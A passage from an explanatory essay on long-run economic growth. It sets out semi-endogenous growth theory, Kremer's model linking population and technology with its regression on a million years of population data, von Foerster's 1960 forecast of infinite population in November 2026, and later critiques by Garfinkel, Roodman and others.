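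These results are less decisive than they sound, because neither theory explained much of the movement in productivity that a straight trend line missed. Over the whole period, with each theory fitted freely to the data, the typical error was 4.35 for the semi-endogenous theory and 4.49 for the fully endogenous one, compared with 4.67 for a trend line that ignored research.

The results also depend on which research is counted. American space and defence research expanded hugely in the 1950s and 1960s, and in some years it made up more than half of the total. If only civilian research is counted, the growth in researchers hardly slows and the share of GDP spent on research rises steadily, so the trends fit Jones's account better. Ha and Howitt object that military research helped to create the computer and modern aircraft, and they report that the cointegration and forecasting tests still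 support their side.

Their data also end in 2000, during a productivity boom. According to Jones, US productivity and research employment have both grown more slowly since around 2003. Growth in research employment fell from 3.4% a year in 1981–2003 to 2.1% in 2003–2018 in the United States, and from 4.1% to 2.8% in the OECD countries. The slowdown forecast by semi-endogenous theory therefore came, but later than predicted, and economists have other explanations for it. When China and Russia are added to the OECD countries, growth in research employment slowed only from 3.2% to 3.0%. It is unclear how much weight to give these two countries, since some Chinese research serves to catch up with existing technology.

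International data have not settled the matter. Ang and Madsen estimated φ at 0.98 across 26 countries and concluded that growing product variety had cancelled out the effect of population on research. Almeida and colleagues quote an exponent on product variety of −0.013 from that study, which is hard to reconcile with this conclusion because full cancellation needs an exponent of one in their version of the equation. Ha and Howitt report that Ulku's study of 41 countries from 1981 to 1997 also found a φ very close to one. Like other estimates of φ, these depend on how the studies measured knowledge.

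A deeper difficulty is that economies can take a long time to reach their long-run growth rate. Suppose technology growth starts at 2% and has a long-run rate of 1%. Jones calculates that growth falls halfway to the long-run rate in 14 years if β is 3, but takes 203 years if β is 0.2. Half a century of data might be enough to test the theory if β is high, but if β is low, a very slow transition could look like decades of steady, fully endogenous growth. Ha and Howitt acknowledge that their whole period may have been such a transition, but argue that a theory whose predictions take so long to appear has little use for policy.

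### Where past growth came from

Jones shows that population growth did not explain most of modern growth even if his semi-endogenous theory is right, though the theory is often taken to mean that it did. He divides the 2% annual growth in US output per person since the 1950s among its sources.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More schooling per worker | 0.5 |
| Larger share of the population in work | 0.2 |
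| Better allocation of people and resources | 0.3 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Larger population, and so more researchers | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Population therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the growth. The other sources have only level effects in the long run, but they have all been rising for decades. The share of people in work, for example, rose from around 55% to 62% as more women took paid jobs.

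The least certain step is the division between a larger research share and a larger population, which together account for the 1.0 point of growth that Jones attributes to ideas. He assumes that r is a third and that the labour force grew by 1% a year, so population growth contributed a third of a point. The remaining two-thirds implies that the share of workers in research rose by 2% a year. This inferred rate is close to the official record. Jones (2002) reports that scientists and engineers doing research rose from about a quarter of 1% of American workers in 1950 to more than three-quarters of 1% in 1993, an increase of about 2.6% a year.

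Official figures may still be misleading because they leave out much inventive work, such as starting a new kind of business. If the true share of people looking for ideas had not risen, r would be 1, and population growth would account for the whole percentage point of growth. If the true share had risen by 4% a year, r would be 0.2, and population growth would account for only 0.2 percentage points.

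None of the other sources can rise without limit. Fewer than a quarter of American adults had finished high school in 1940 and more than 80% had by 1993, so most of that gain cannot happen again. The share of workers in research also has a limit, but it can rise for much longer. At 2% a year, it would take about 140 years to grow from 0.75% to 12%.

Better training cannot replace more researchers indefinitely either. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive, 20 years of education raise every generation's productivity by the same amount. For researchers' quality to keep growing exponentially, people whose parents had twice as much education and skill would have to learn twice as much in an hour, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that they do.

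Jones's estimates imply that income per person will grow by 0.3% a year once these sources level off, provided that the population keeps growing by 1% a year. Income per person would then take about 230 years to double, compared with 35 years at the usual US rate. In Ha and Howitt's theory, growth need not slow in this way as long as the economy keeps spending the same share of its output on research.

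## Kremer's model of population and technology

Kremer used estimates of world population spanning a million years to test whether more people make technology grow faster, a question that fifty years of data from rich countries could not settle. No statistics on research or productivity go back that far, but population estimates may be enough in a Malthusian economy, because population grows only as fast as technology allows.

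### The simple model

The simple model has one equation each for output, population and technology. Output, Y, depends on the technology level A, the population L and the amount of land T:

Y = A × L^α × T^(1−α)

Here α is labour's share of output, and 1 − α is land's share. The amount of land never changes, so we can choose units in which T is 1. Dividing output by the number of people gives income per person, y:

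y = A / L^(1−α)

Better technology raises income per person, and a larger population lowers it because more people share the same land. If land's share of output is a third, doubling the population without improving technology cuts income per person by 21%.

Write ȳ for the income at which births equal deaths, which need not be bare survival. In the simple model, population adjusts at once, so income always equals ȳ. Solving for L gives:

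L = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

growth rate of population = growth rate of technology / (1 − α)

With land's share at a third, population therefore grows three times as fast as technology.

The last equation concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions. Kremer also assumes that existing technology helps inventors as much as it helps farmers, which means that φ is one. Together these assumptions give:

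growth rate of technology = g × L

The constant g is research productivity per person. The equation is Romer's version of the idea production function, with λ and φ both equal to one and the whole population counted as research effort. L includes everyone whose inventions can spread to everyone else, however slowly, so the equation does not imply that large countries grow faster than small ones.

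Putting the invention equation into the population equation gives the model's main result:

growth rate of population = g / (1 − α) × L

In Kremer's model, the population growth rate is proportional to population, so growth is hyperbolic. If a population of 100 million grows by 0.05% a year, a population of 200 million will grow by 0.1% and one of 400 million by 0.2%. If technology instead improved at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to population, population would grow exponentially.

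### Where the premises came from

Kremer takes the premise that technology limits population from Malthus. Ashraf and Galor tested this premise by comparing countries between the years 1 and 1500. Countries with better technology and more productive land had denser populations but not significantly higher living standards.

The idea that more people means more inventors goes back at least to William Petty, who argued in 1682 that an ingenious person is more likely to turn up among 4 million people than among 400. Kuznets (1960) gave a modern version in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*. If 0.05% of people are geniuses, a country of 10 million has 5,000 of them and a country of 20 million has 10,000, provided the additional people are as well educated and equipped as the rest. Kuznets expected the output of knowledge to rise even faster than the number of inventors, which would put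 λ above one. Discoveries in chemistry help physicists, so a larger group that covers more fields gains more from each, and creative people do better in the dense intellectual life of cities. He admitted that the argument was "clearly venturesome", partly because it implies that better training can't make up for smaller numbers.

Julian Simon popularised the idea in *The Ultimate Resource*. His chapter *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity* stresses that many improvements come from people with little education or pay, such as a supermarket clerk who finds a quicker way to wrap meat. If that is right, the whole population is a reasonable measure of research effort for most of history, when few people did research for a living.

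The economist Ester Boserup argued instead that population affects technology because people adopt new methods when their numbers outgrow what the old ones can support. In 1988, Ronald Lee combined her view with Malthus's in a model that produces accelerating population growth, and Kremer's simple model closely resembles it. But Kremer rejects Boserup's mechanism. If hardship drove invention, rising incomes should have slowed it, but incomes and the rate of technological change have risen together over most of history.

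China and India challenge the premise that more people produce more ideas, since both had enormous populations but, until recently, produced little new technology for their size. Kremer suggests that poor people may have less chance to invent. If so, population growth adds potential inventors but makes each of them poorer. With land's share at a third, the loss outweighs the gain only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. In the long run, income in the model stays constant as population grows, so this loss disappears. Simon prefers David Hume's explanation that competition between Europe's small states restrained their rulers and left people freer to innovate than they were in China's single empire. In Kremer's equation, such institutions change g. This doesn't undermine the model as long as they vary independently of population and their effects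 average out over time.

It is harder to believe that g was constant over a million years. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, points out that Kremer's series begins with *Homo erectus*, and that human skull capacity has since grown from around 900 to 1,350 cubic centimetres. Collins and two colleagues built a version of the model in which a larger population also produces more mutations, some of which make people more inventive. In their model, evolution speeds up growth early on but contributes almost nothing to the final acceleration, which comes from population size.

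### How much acceleration depends on land and on the difficulty of ideas

The simple model sets β to zero, which conflicts with the modern record of more researchers without faster growth. Kremer therefore also uses the general equation that Jones had proposed in an early draft:

growth rate of technology = g × L^λ × A^(−β)

In a Malthusian economy, A is proportional to L^(1−α), because technology has to improve that much to keep a larger population at the same income. Replacing A and dividing by land's share, as before, gives:

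growth rate of population is proportional to L^(λ − β(1−α))

If the exponent is one, doubling the population doubles its growth rate, as in the simple model. If it is zero, the growth rate stays the same. Groth (2014), in *Michael Kremer's population-breeds-ideas model*, works through these cases with λ set to one. With an exponent of zero or less, the economy stays Malthusian because population keeps up with technology. With any exponent above zero, growth accelerates until population can no longer keep up with technology, and living standards begin a lasting rise.

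The exponent is positive exactly when r, the returns to research, exceeds land's share. Erdil and colleagues derived the same condition, r + α > 1, for an economy that accumulates capital, where machines play the role that people play here. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) applies it to AI systems that can replace workers, since investment could then expand the workforce.

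Population history reveals only the value of the whole exponent, which Kremer puts at about one. To find λ and β separately, he adds a second equation from the modern economy, where technology in the long run grows at λn/β. He assumes that technology grows at 2% a year, that population grows at 1%, and that α is 2/3:

- Modern growth requires λ/β = 2, so λ = 2β.
- Population history requires λ − β/3 = 1.
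- Substituting 2β for λ gives 5β/3 = 1, so β = 3/5, λ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5.

On these figures, people become somewhat more productive inventors as their numbers grow, as Kuznets expected, and ideas become only slightly harder to find. But r is 2, about six times the one-third that Jones considers consistent with US data. The values differ because Kremer compares technology growth with population growth, whereas research effort has grown several times faster than population. If r and land's share are both one-third, λ − β/3 is always zero, so no values of λ and β can satisfy both equations.

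The table shows how the exponent changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | λ | β | Land's share | Exponent | Effect of doubling the population on its growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 1 | 0 | any | 1 | × 2 |
| Kremer's two equations | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1 | × 2 |
| Each invention adds a fixed amount to technology | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 | × 1.59 |
| Modern estimates | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 0 | no change |
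| Modern estimates, less land | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | × 1.62 |

If β is 3, each time technology doubles, it takes eight times as many people to keep it growing at the same rate. If land's share is a third, doubling technology also allows the population to grow eightfold, so the additional inventors exactly offset the greater difficulty of inventing, and growth no longer accelerates. If land's share is only a tenth, doubling technology supports 1,024 times as many people, far more than the eightfold increase needed to maintain the growth rate, so growth still accelerates.

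The result therefore requires that more people find more ideas, that better technology feeds more people, and that ideas do not become too much harder to find. The limit on that last condition depends on land's share. Kremer considers a third a generous estimate of the share, since landlords usually took less than half of sharecroppers' crops and even very poor economies did more than farm. He uses a tenth in an example that includes capital. But β could also be above 3. Bloom and colleagues put it at 3.4 in a 2017 version of their study, which makes the exponent slightly negative when land's share is a third. All such estimates come from the modern United States, and conditions may have been quite different for Bronze Age inventors.

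Kremer also considers whether technology could have accelerated independently of population. An exponent of one is equally consistent with λ = 0 and φ = 4, which would make the growth rate of technology depend only on its existing level. In that case, the doubling of technology after the Second World War should have raised its growth rate eightfold, but it did not. He argues that φ cannot have been above one, because growth would then have accelerated at an increasing rate. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, but it did not rise by another 1.5 points in the twentieth. If φ is at most one and the exponent is about one, λ must be about one or higher. Kremer concedes that φ might have been about four until recently and then dropped below one, but he finds this implausible because innovation now relies more on systematic science and less on tinkering.

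The share of people looking for ideas may also have risen. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) presents a successor to Kremer's model in which this share depends on how much of the economy's output goes to inventors. In its simulation, the number of new ideas per year rises by a factor of 110,000 between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. Larger population accounts for a factor of 108, the help of earlier ideas in finding new ones for a factor of 4, and better rewards for inventors for a factor of 245. On this account, population growth matters a great deal, but institutions such as property rights matter more. Jones chose the path of these rewards partly to make the model match the population data, so this breakdown is an interpretation of history rather than a measurement.

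### Why population growth eventually falls

In the simple model, population growth rises forever. Kremer's fuller version allows for the limit on how many children people can have by making population growth depend on income. Growth is negative when people are very poor, rises with income up to some level, and falls beyond that.

While technology improves slowly, population nearly keeps up. With land's share at a third, population growth of 0.3% a year offsets technology growth of 0.1%. Technology growth of 0.5% requires population growth of 1.5%, and people have that many surviving children only if they are somewhat better off. Income therefore rises slowly as technology accelerates. Technology growth of 1% would require population growth of 3%, but the fastest growth in Kremer's data is 2.0% a year, in the 1960s. Once population can no longer keep up, income rises quickly and soon passes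 the level at which population growth peaks, after which population growth starts to fall.

In the model, the slowdown thus comes from prosperity rather than from famine or a shortage of resources. Kremer takes the fall in births at high incomes from other research instead of deriving it. He lists several possible reasons, including more education and the growing value of parents' time, especially women's. Jones derives both the rise and the fall from a single choice between working and raising children. At low wages, most income goes on subsistence, so a pay rise leaves parents with much more to spend on everything, including children. Subsistence takes only a small share of income at high wages, and the main effect of a further rise is that parents give up more pay for each hour they spend on children. Births therefore rise with wages and then fall, if people are willing enough to substitute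 other consumption for children.

In Kremer's fuller model, the population keeps increasing after its growth rate starts to fall. If φ is one, technology growth keeps rising with population. If φ is below one, technology growth is still likely to rise for some time, because earlier population growth affects it with a delay. Income per person grows faster because technology is accelerating and fewer additional people have to share the land.

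What happens in the end depends on births. If deaths exceed births in a rich world, population shrinks toward zero whatever the value of φ. If population instead keeps growing at a steady rate n and φ is below one, income per person settles at:

long-run growth rate of income per person = (r − (1 − α)) × n

Income growth again depends on how r compares with land's share. Suppose population grows by 1% a year and land's share is a third. With Kremer's r of 2, income grows by about 1.7% a year. With r at a third, income does not grow, because crowding on the land cancels the benefit of new ideas.

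### Kremer's regression

To test the main prediction, Kremer assembled estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. They come from Edward Deevey for the period before 10,000 BC, from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the years from then to 1900, and mostly from the United Nations after that. The estimates before 200 BC are based on archaeology and anthropology, while many later ones draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. The data cover 37 periods, which range in length from 700,000 years for the first to ten years for the last.

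Kremer regressed the annual population growth rate in each period on the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.524 percentage points more growth a year (standard error 0.026). The slope would have been zero if technology had improved at a constant rate unrelated to population. The intercept was close to zero, as the simple model requires, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. The table compares the fitted line with some of the data.

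| Start of period | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005% | 0.000% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.139% | 0.024% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.087% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.189% | 0.137% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.249% | 0.220% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.575% | 0.469% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.831% | 0.849% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.015% | 1.580% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.810% | 2.330% |

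Heinz von Foerster and two other engineers noticed the pattern before Kremer did. In 1960, they fitted a similar curve without using any economic theory and calculated, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

The oldest figures are the least reliable, so Kremer repeated the test on the 27 periods after 200 BC. The slope hardly changed, at 0.537. Giving longer periods more weight produced slopes of 0.504 for the whole series and 0.548 after 200 BC, although population then explained less of the variation, 62% and 79%. Using periods of about 200 years doubled the slope to 1.11. Kremer expected an increase, because growth speeds up within a long period, so average growth is higher than the starting population would suggest. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82, and he also found positive slopes for Europe,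 China and India separately.

Random errors in the data should weaken Kremer's finding that larger populations grow faster, rather than create it. If historians underestimate the population at one date, growth over the next period looks too fast, and a small population appears to go with rapid growth. A more serious danger is that the historians filled gaps in the data with their own theory. Kremer argues that McEvedy and Jones thought population rose after a major invention and then levelled off, which would not produce a steady acceleration.

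Kremer also estimated the exponent from the data. The estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the years included and the weight given to long periods, and he warns against taking them too precisely. The modern values with a land share of a third imply an exponent of zero, well below this range. Either those values are wrong for the distant past, or something besides population also sped up technological progress.

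The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations, since it contains no measure of technology and other causes may have risen along with population. Kremer replies that few other causes could have risen in a way that fits the data, because population growth increased faster and faster. The calendar year, for example, explains almost none of it. He also presents separate evidence from regions that had no contact with each other.

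The close fit also depends a good deal on recent centuries, when population and its growth rate were far higher than before. When Kremer ended the series at successively later dates, without giving longer periods more weight, the relationship became statistically significant by 4000 BC on the usual test. It lost significance when the Roman Empire began to decline in the second century, and again after the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. From 1500 on, it was significant at every date except during the wars and upheavals of 1600 to 1650. Kremer answers that disasters obscure the trend over short periods, and that population growth clearly rose over long ones. It averaged 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600.

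Those two averages support acceleration, but not a growth rate proportional to population. On Kremer's figures, the average population was about 20 million in the earlier period and 270 million in the later one. A proportional growth rate would have risen about thirteenfold, but the actual rate only doubled. A weaker relationship would still be enough for the model's main conclusion. A comment on the essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* points out that growth heads for infinity at a finite date if the growth rate is proportional to size raised to any power above zero. The commenter estimates this exponent at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, which means each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half.

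## How the population model failed over time

Kremer's proportional rule broke down in the 1960s, when the growth rate of world population stopped rising and began to fall. Good statistics establish this break, and its cause is a fall in births. Critics also doubt that the rule held before about 1500, but that dispute is largely about whether population estimates for those centuries are reliable.

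### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Animals that can't communicate mostly compete with one another, so crowding slows their growth. People can form coalitions against nature, and the three engineers reasoned that a larger human population might therefore grow faster. This curve fitted their estimates best:

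population in year t = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The expression in brackets is the number of years left until late 2026, when the formula divides by zero. The growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, so it was 1.5% in 1960 and reaches almost 10% when ten years are left. The exponent of 0.99 makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to population, as in Kremer's simple model. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, the doubling time should have fallen from about 30 years in 1960 to five years in 2016 and six months in late 2025.

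The three engineers gave their predicted date, November 13, 2026, a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, suspects that the date was chosen before the least-squares fit, since fixing it makes the rest of the calculation much easier.

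The table sets the formula against what happened. The actual populations are Kremer's up to 1990 and United Nations estimates after that.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth by the formula | Actual growth until the next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
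| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 0.8% |

Accounts of when the formula failed differ by more than a decade. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) reports that the formula tracked population closely until the late 1970s. Shendruk and the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also quotes, put the break in the 1990s. Both dates make sense. Actual growth fell below the formula's rate in the 1970s, but population was already above the formula's curve and stayed near it until the curve caught up in about 1994.

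After that, the gap widened very quickly. The formula gives 205 billion people for the start of 2026. Even if the predicted date is moved to 2032, the latest the stated margin allows, the formula gives 33 billion for November 2026. The actual population is around 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

### What Kremer's line implies today

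Kremer's regression fails in the same way, though less severely. It associates each additional billion people with 0.524 percentage points more population growth a year. For a population of 8.3 billion, it predicts growth of 4.3% a year, which would add about 360 million people in the first year and double the population in 16 years. The UN estimates imply growth of about 0.8%, or some 70 million people a year.

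The economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the 1960 forecast in a 2026 comment in *Science*. TechSpot, whose report links to the comment, dates the weakening of the relationship between population and growth to the mid-1960s. By the 1980s, births in developed countries had fallen below the level needed to replace the population, and birth rates were falling quickly in developing countries. Adding UN figures up to 2023 therefore weakens Kremer's result. The last six decades are a tiny part of the million-year record, but they contain the largest populations, which have the most influence on a fitted line.

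Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objects that Birchenall takes the forecast too literally. Rocha discussed the 1960 paper with von Foerster and reports that the date was a tongue-in-cheek way to make a serious point, that people respond to their circumstances, so a fixed curve fitted to their past is useless for predicting their future. The paper supports this reading, since it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control on population that would keep the average family at just above two children.

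Rocha's defence works better for von Foerster than for Kremer, who used the same curve as evidence of how technology and population drive each other. Even von Foerster expected that society would have to impose the limit, with measures such as heavy taxes on large families. Cohen criticises him for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children.

Kremer's fuller model did allow for a long rise in income eventually reducing population growth. In that model, technology growth is still likely to keep rising for some time, because the population keeps growing.

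World population is now 2.75 times as large as in 1960. Suppose that technology was growing by 1.4% a year in 1960, which is the average for US productivity in the second half of the century, and count the whole population as research effort, as Kremer does. The idea production function then gives these rates for 2026:

| Assumptions | λ | β | Technology growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer's simple model | 1 | 0 | 3.8% |
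| Kremer's two equations | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.1% |
| Modern estimates | 1 | 3 | 0.6% |

The official US figure averaged 0.9% a year between 1987 and 2025, well below both of Kremer's versions. It is somewhat above the 0.6% that follows from modern estimates, as expected, because the number of researchers grew faster than population.

Kremer anticipated part of this problem. He accepted that steady postwar productivity growth was evidence against a φ of one, but listed ways φ might still be one. The steadiness might be temporary, economists might be measuring technological change badly, or something rival, which people cannot share as they share ideas, might have replaced invention as the main limit on growth. More than 30 years later, the first explanation has become hard to maintain. As for the second, economists would have to be missing more than half of all technological progress for even the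 version with a β of 0.6 to hold.

### How much anyone knows about ancient populations

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel asked whether growth had been speeding up since the beginning of farming. He compared Kremer's account with a simpler one, in which growth stepped up once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. The simpler account explained the evidence at least as well, and he found almost no evidence that the step continued an older trend.

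Garfinkel's main complaint was about the data. As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's estimates between 10,000 BC and 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at newer archaeological data and concluded that the most reliable series were, if anything, slightly at odds with steady acceleration.

For the period before 10,000 BC, Kremer relied on population estimates by the ecologist Edward Deevey. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, explains that Deevey assumed people had spread over an ever larger area during the past million years and lived ever more densely. Multiplying area by density under these assumptions gives accelerating growth regardless of what actually happened. The assumption about density is doubtful, because hunter-gatherers who moved into temperate regions found less food there than in tropical forests and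 grasslands, and modern hunter-gatherers live at lower densities in such places. Deevey later wrote that his treatment "was not very professional".

According to TechSpot, early population figures also rest partly on assumptions about technology and land use. If a historian infers from a region's better tools that it held more people, the resulting figures can't serve as independent evidence that technology and population rose together.

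A moderate error in one population estimate can remove most of the acceleration in growth. In Kremer's data, average growth doubled after AD 1, from 0.037% to 0.073% a year. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who discussed the essay with Garfinkel, points out that this comparison is sensitive to a 50% error in the AD 1 estimate, and thinks the actual error could easily be larger. If 255 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.047%, which are too close to tell apart with these data.

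Birchenall tested how far the hyperbolic pattern depends on recent centuries. He fitted a hyperbolic curve to Kremer's figures up to two different dates and projected it forward. The data up to 200 BC are consistent with hyperbolic growth, but the projected population reaches its present size by about AD 1000. Growth slowed between 200 BC and 1500, and the data up to 1500 show no hyperbolic growth. Projecting them forward gives fewer than a billion people in 2000.

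This casts doubt on a claim in the 1960 paper. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted their date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But they assumed that Charlemagne already knew growth was hyperbolic, which the figures available to him would not have shown.

According to Birchenall, three constant growth rates describe the same history remarkably well. Population grew by 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, by 0.05% until 300 years ago, and by 0.7% since. Starting from Kremer's 125,000 people a million years ago, these rates give about 7 million at the beginning of farming, 840 million around 1700 and 6.8 billion in 2007. Kremer's figures for the first two dates are 4 million and 610 million, and the 2007 result is close to the true number. But with three rates and two dates of change to choose, a close fit to such a simple rise isn't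 surprising.

Economists can also measure productivity directly instead of counting people. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated productivity in England between 1250 and 1870 from wages and population, allowing for the effects of the plague. They found no productivity growth before 1600. Growth then averaged about 2% a decade until 1800, and about 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

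If land's share of output is a third, Kremer's line implies that technology grows 0.7% a decade in a world of 400 million people, roughly the average population for the centuries before 1600. On that basis, technology should have improved by more than a quarter between 1250 and 1600, but England's record shows none of this improvement. England could have missed advances made elsewhere, so this doesn't refute a theory of the whole world. But the late and fairly sudden start of growth in England looks more like Garfinkel's single step than a slow build-up.

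Garfinkel also has doubts about the theory itself. From some reading in the history of agriculture, he suspects that innovation contributed less to early growth than Kremer assumes. He adds a thought experiment, which he admits is slightly unfair. Suppose the world of 10,000 BC had as many people as the world of 2020, and ideas get even a little harder to find as technology improves. Kremer's equation then implies that those hunter-gatherers would have innovated faster than people do now, since they had the same numbers and easier discoveries ahead of them. The model could avoid this result by accounting for their lack of writing, schools and laboratories, but it would then no longer explain growth mainly by population.

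### Growth that rises with size, but not in proportion

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested too narrow a claim. Write y for the size of the economy:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

The constant s determines how fast growth proceeds. In Kremer's simple model, B is one, but growth is hyperbolic for any B above zero. Showing that B is below one but still positive therefore counts against Kremer's version, but not against accelerating growth.

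Garfinkel accepted this criticism and proposed a test he would consider fair. If accurate population data existed from 5000 BC to 1700, the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5.

Roodman also complained that people on both sides judged the fit of their curves by eye. Any curve fits if whatever it misses can be counted as unexplained error, so a proper test has to specify how the errors behave. Kremer had checked his errors, but Roodman went further and built a model in which chance events affect everything that follows. An epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, for example, and all later growth would then start from a lower base. The model therefore produces a range of possible histories, which he can compare with the actual one.

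Roodman fitted this model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and obtained a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The model fit well, with most observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. But the standard error assumes the data are accurate. Income per person hardly changed before about 1800, so output estimates for that period mostly reproduce the population estimates, and the doubts about ancient populations also apply to his result. The fit is also weaker at the critical moment. When Roodman used only data up to 1700, the model underpredicted output in 1820, with a p-value of about 0.1.

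When the model is projected forward from 2019, world output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, and the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman doesn't take either figure literally, since infinite output would break the laws of physics. He built the model as an "outside view", a forecast based only on the long-run record, to compare with the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

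Recent growth is already slower than the projection requires. Ignoring chance events, the time left on such a curve is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year, and a curve with that growth rate in 2019 would reach infinity around 2069. To reach infinity in 2047, the economy would have needed to be growing 6 or 7% a year in 2019. Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, considers the modern slowdown among the main evidence against it.

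Roodman answers that steady growth is harder to explain. Models in which ideas, people and capital all respond to one another almost never produce it unless the economist assumes it. Jones derives it from population growth, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. Jones would reply that a rising share of people in research offset the decline. If so, the steady growth was partly a coincidence and may not last, as Roodman also suspects. Based on Jones's figures, though, growth is more likely to slow than to speed up.

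He concludes that output won't become infinite but may still rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI. Alternatively, the economy may collapse if its growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. Either way, he thinks the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

### A few separate jumps

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson instead described two million years of world output as the sum of several exponential processes, each with its own constant growth rate. In his model, every process was present from the start, but the faster ones began too small to notice until they overtook the rest.

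A simple example shows how this produces a jump in the growth rate. Suppose that 99% of people have a way of life that lets their numbers grow by 0.05% a year, while the other 1% have a new one that lets theirs grow by 0.5%. The total population at first grows by 0.055% a year. After about a thousand years, the two groups are equal in size and the total grows by 0.28% a year, and after another thousand, by almost 0.5%. The total's growth rate has risen ninefold, though each group's own rate has stayed constant.

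This kind of acceleration can happen without feedback from population to technology. But the origin of the faster way of life still has to be explained, and Roodman objects that Hanson doesn't give an explanation. Taken literally, Hanson's account implies that the seeds of the Industrial Revolution were present in our ape-like ancestors and took two million years to become visible.

Christiano objects that a model with three growth rates fits the centuries after 1500 very badly, even though it has many more adjustable parameters than a hyperbola and so should fit much better. He also warns against reading too much into apparent breaks. When he simulated continuous acceleration with random disturbances, he could often fit the results well by splicing together two unrelated curves.

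Archaeologists can use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to how many people were alive. These counts often show isolated bursts of growth between 10,000 BC and AD 1, at different times in different places. Garfinkel treats the bursts as evidence against a smooth trend. Christiano distrusts the method because the remains people leave behind change with their way of life.

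Roodman grants that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and calls the radiocarbon evidence his favourite part of Garfinkel's work. Garfinkel thinks early growth was probably too irregular to fit either kind of curve, with a rough upper limit in each era. They disagree less than it first appears, and their disagreement matters more for explaining past growth than for forecasting. Hanson and Garfinkel both forecast faster growth without relying on population as the cause. Hanson's extrapolation suggests that the economy will at some point enter a new phase in which it doubles within days, and Garfinkel reasons that because the growth rate has jumped twice, it will more likely than not jump again.

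### Which premise each failure damages

Kremer's argument depends on technology increasing population and population improving technology. The link from technology to population broke after 1960. Better technology now makes people richer, and richer people have had fewer children, so an invention no longer increases the number of potential inventors as it did in a Malthusian economy.

The link from population to technology could still hold, since each additional researcher may be as useful as ever. But technology growth has not risen with population since 1960, which is evidence against any version of that link with a β close to zero. A β of about 3 is still consistent with the data.

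The weakness of the evidence before 1500 doesn't directly undermine either link. Both can hold while population grows at a constant rate, if ideas become harder to find as fast as the number of inventors grows, as modern estimates imply when land's share is a third. Population could therefore have mattered even if its growth did not accelerate. But without acceleration, the main historical reason for thinking it mattered as much as Kremer claimed would be gone, and a single series for the whole world can't separate the effect of population from that of everything else that changed along with it.

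## What isolated societies show about population and technology

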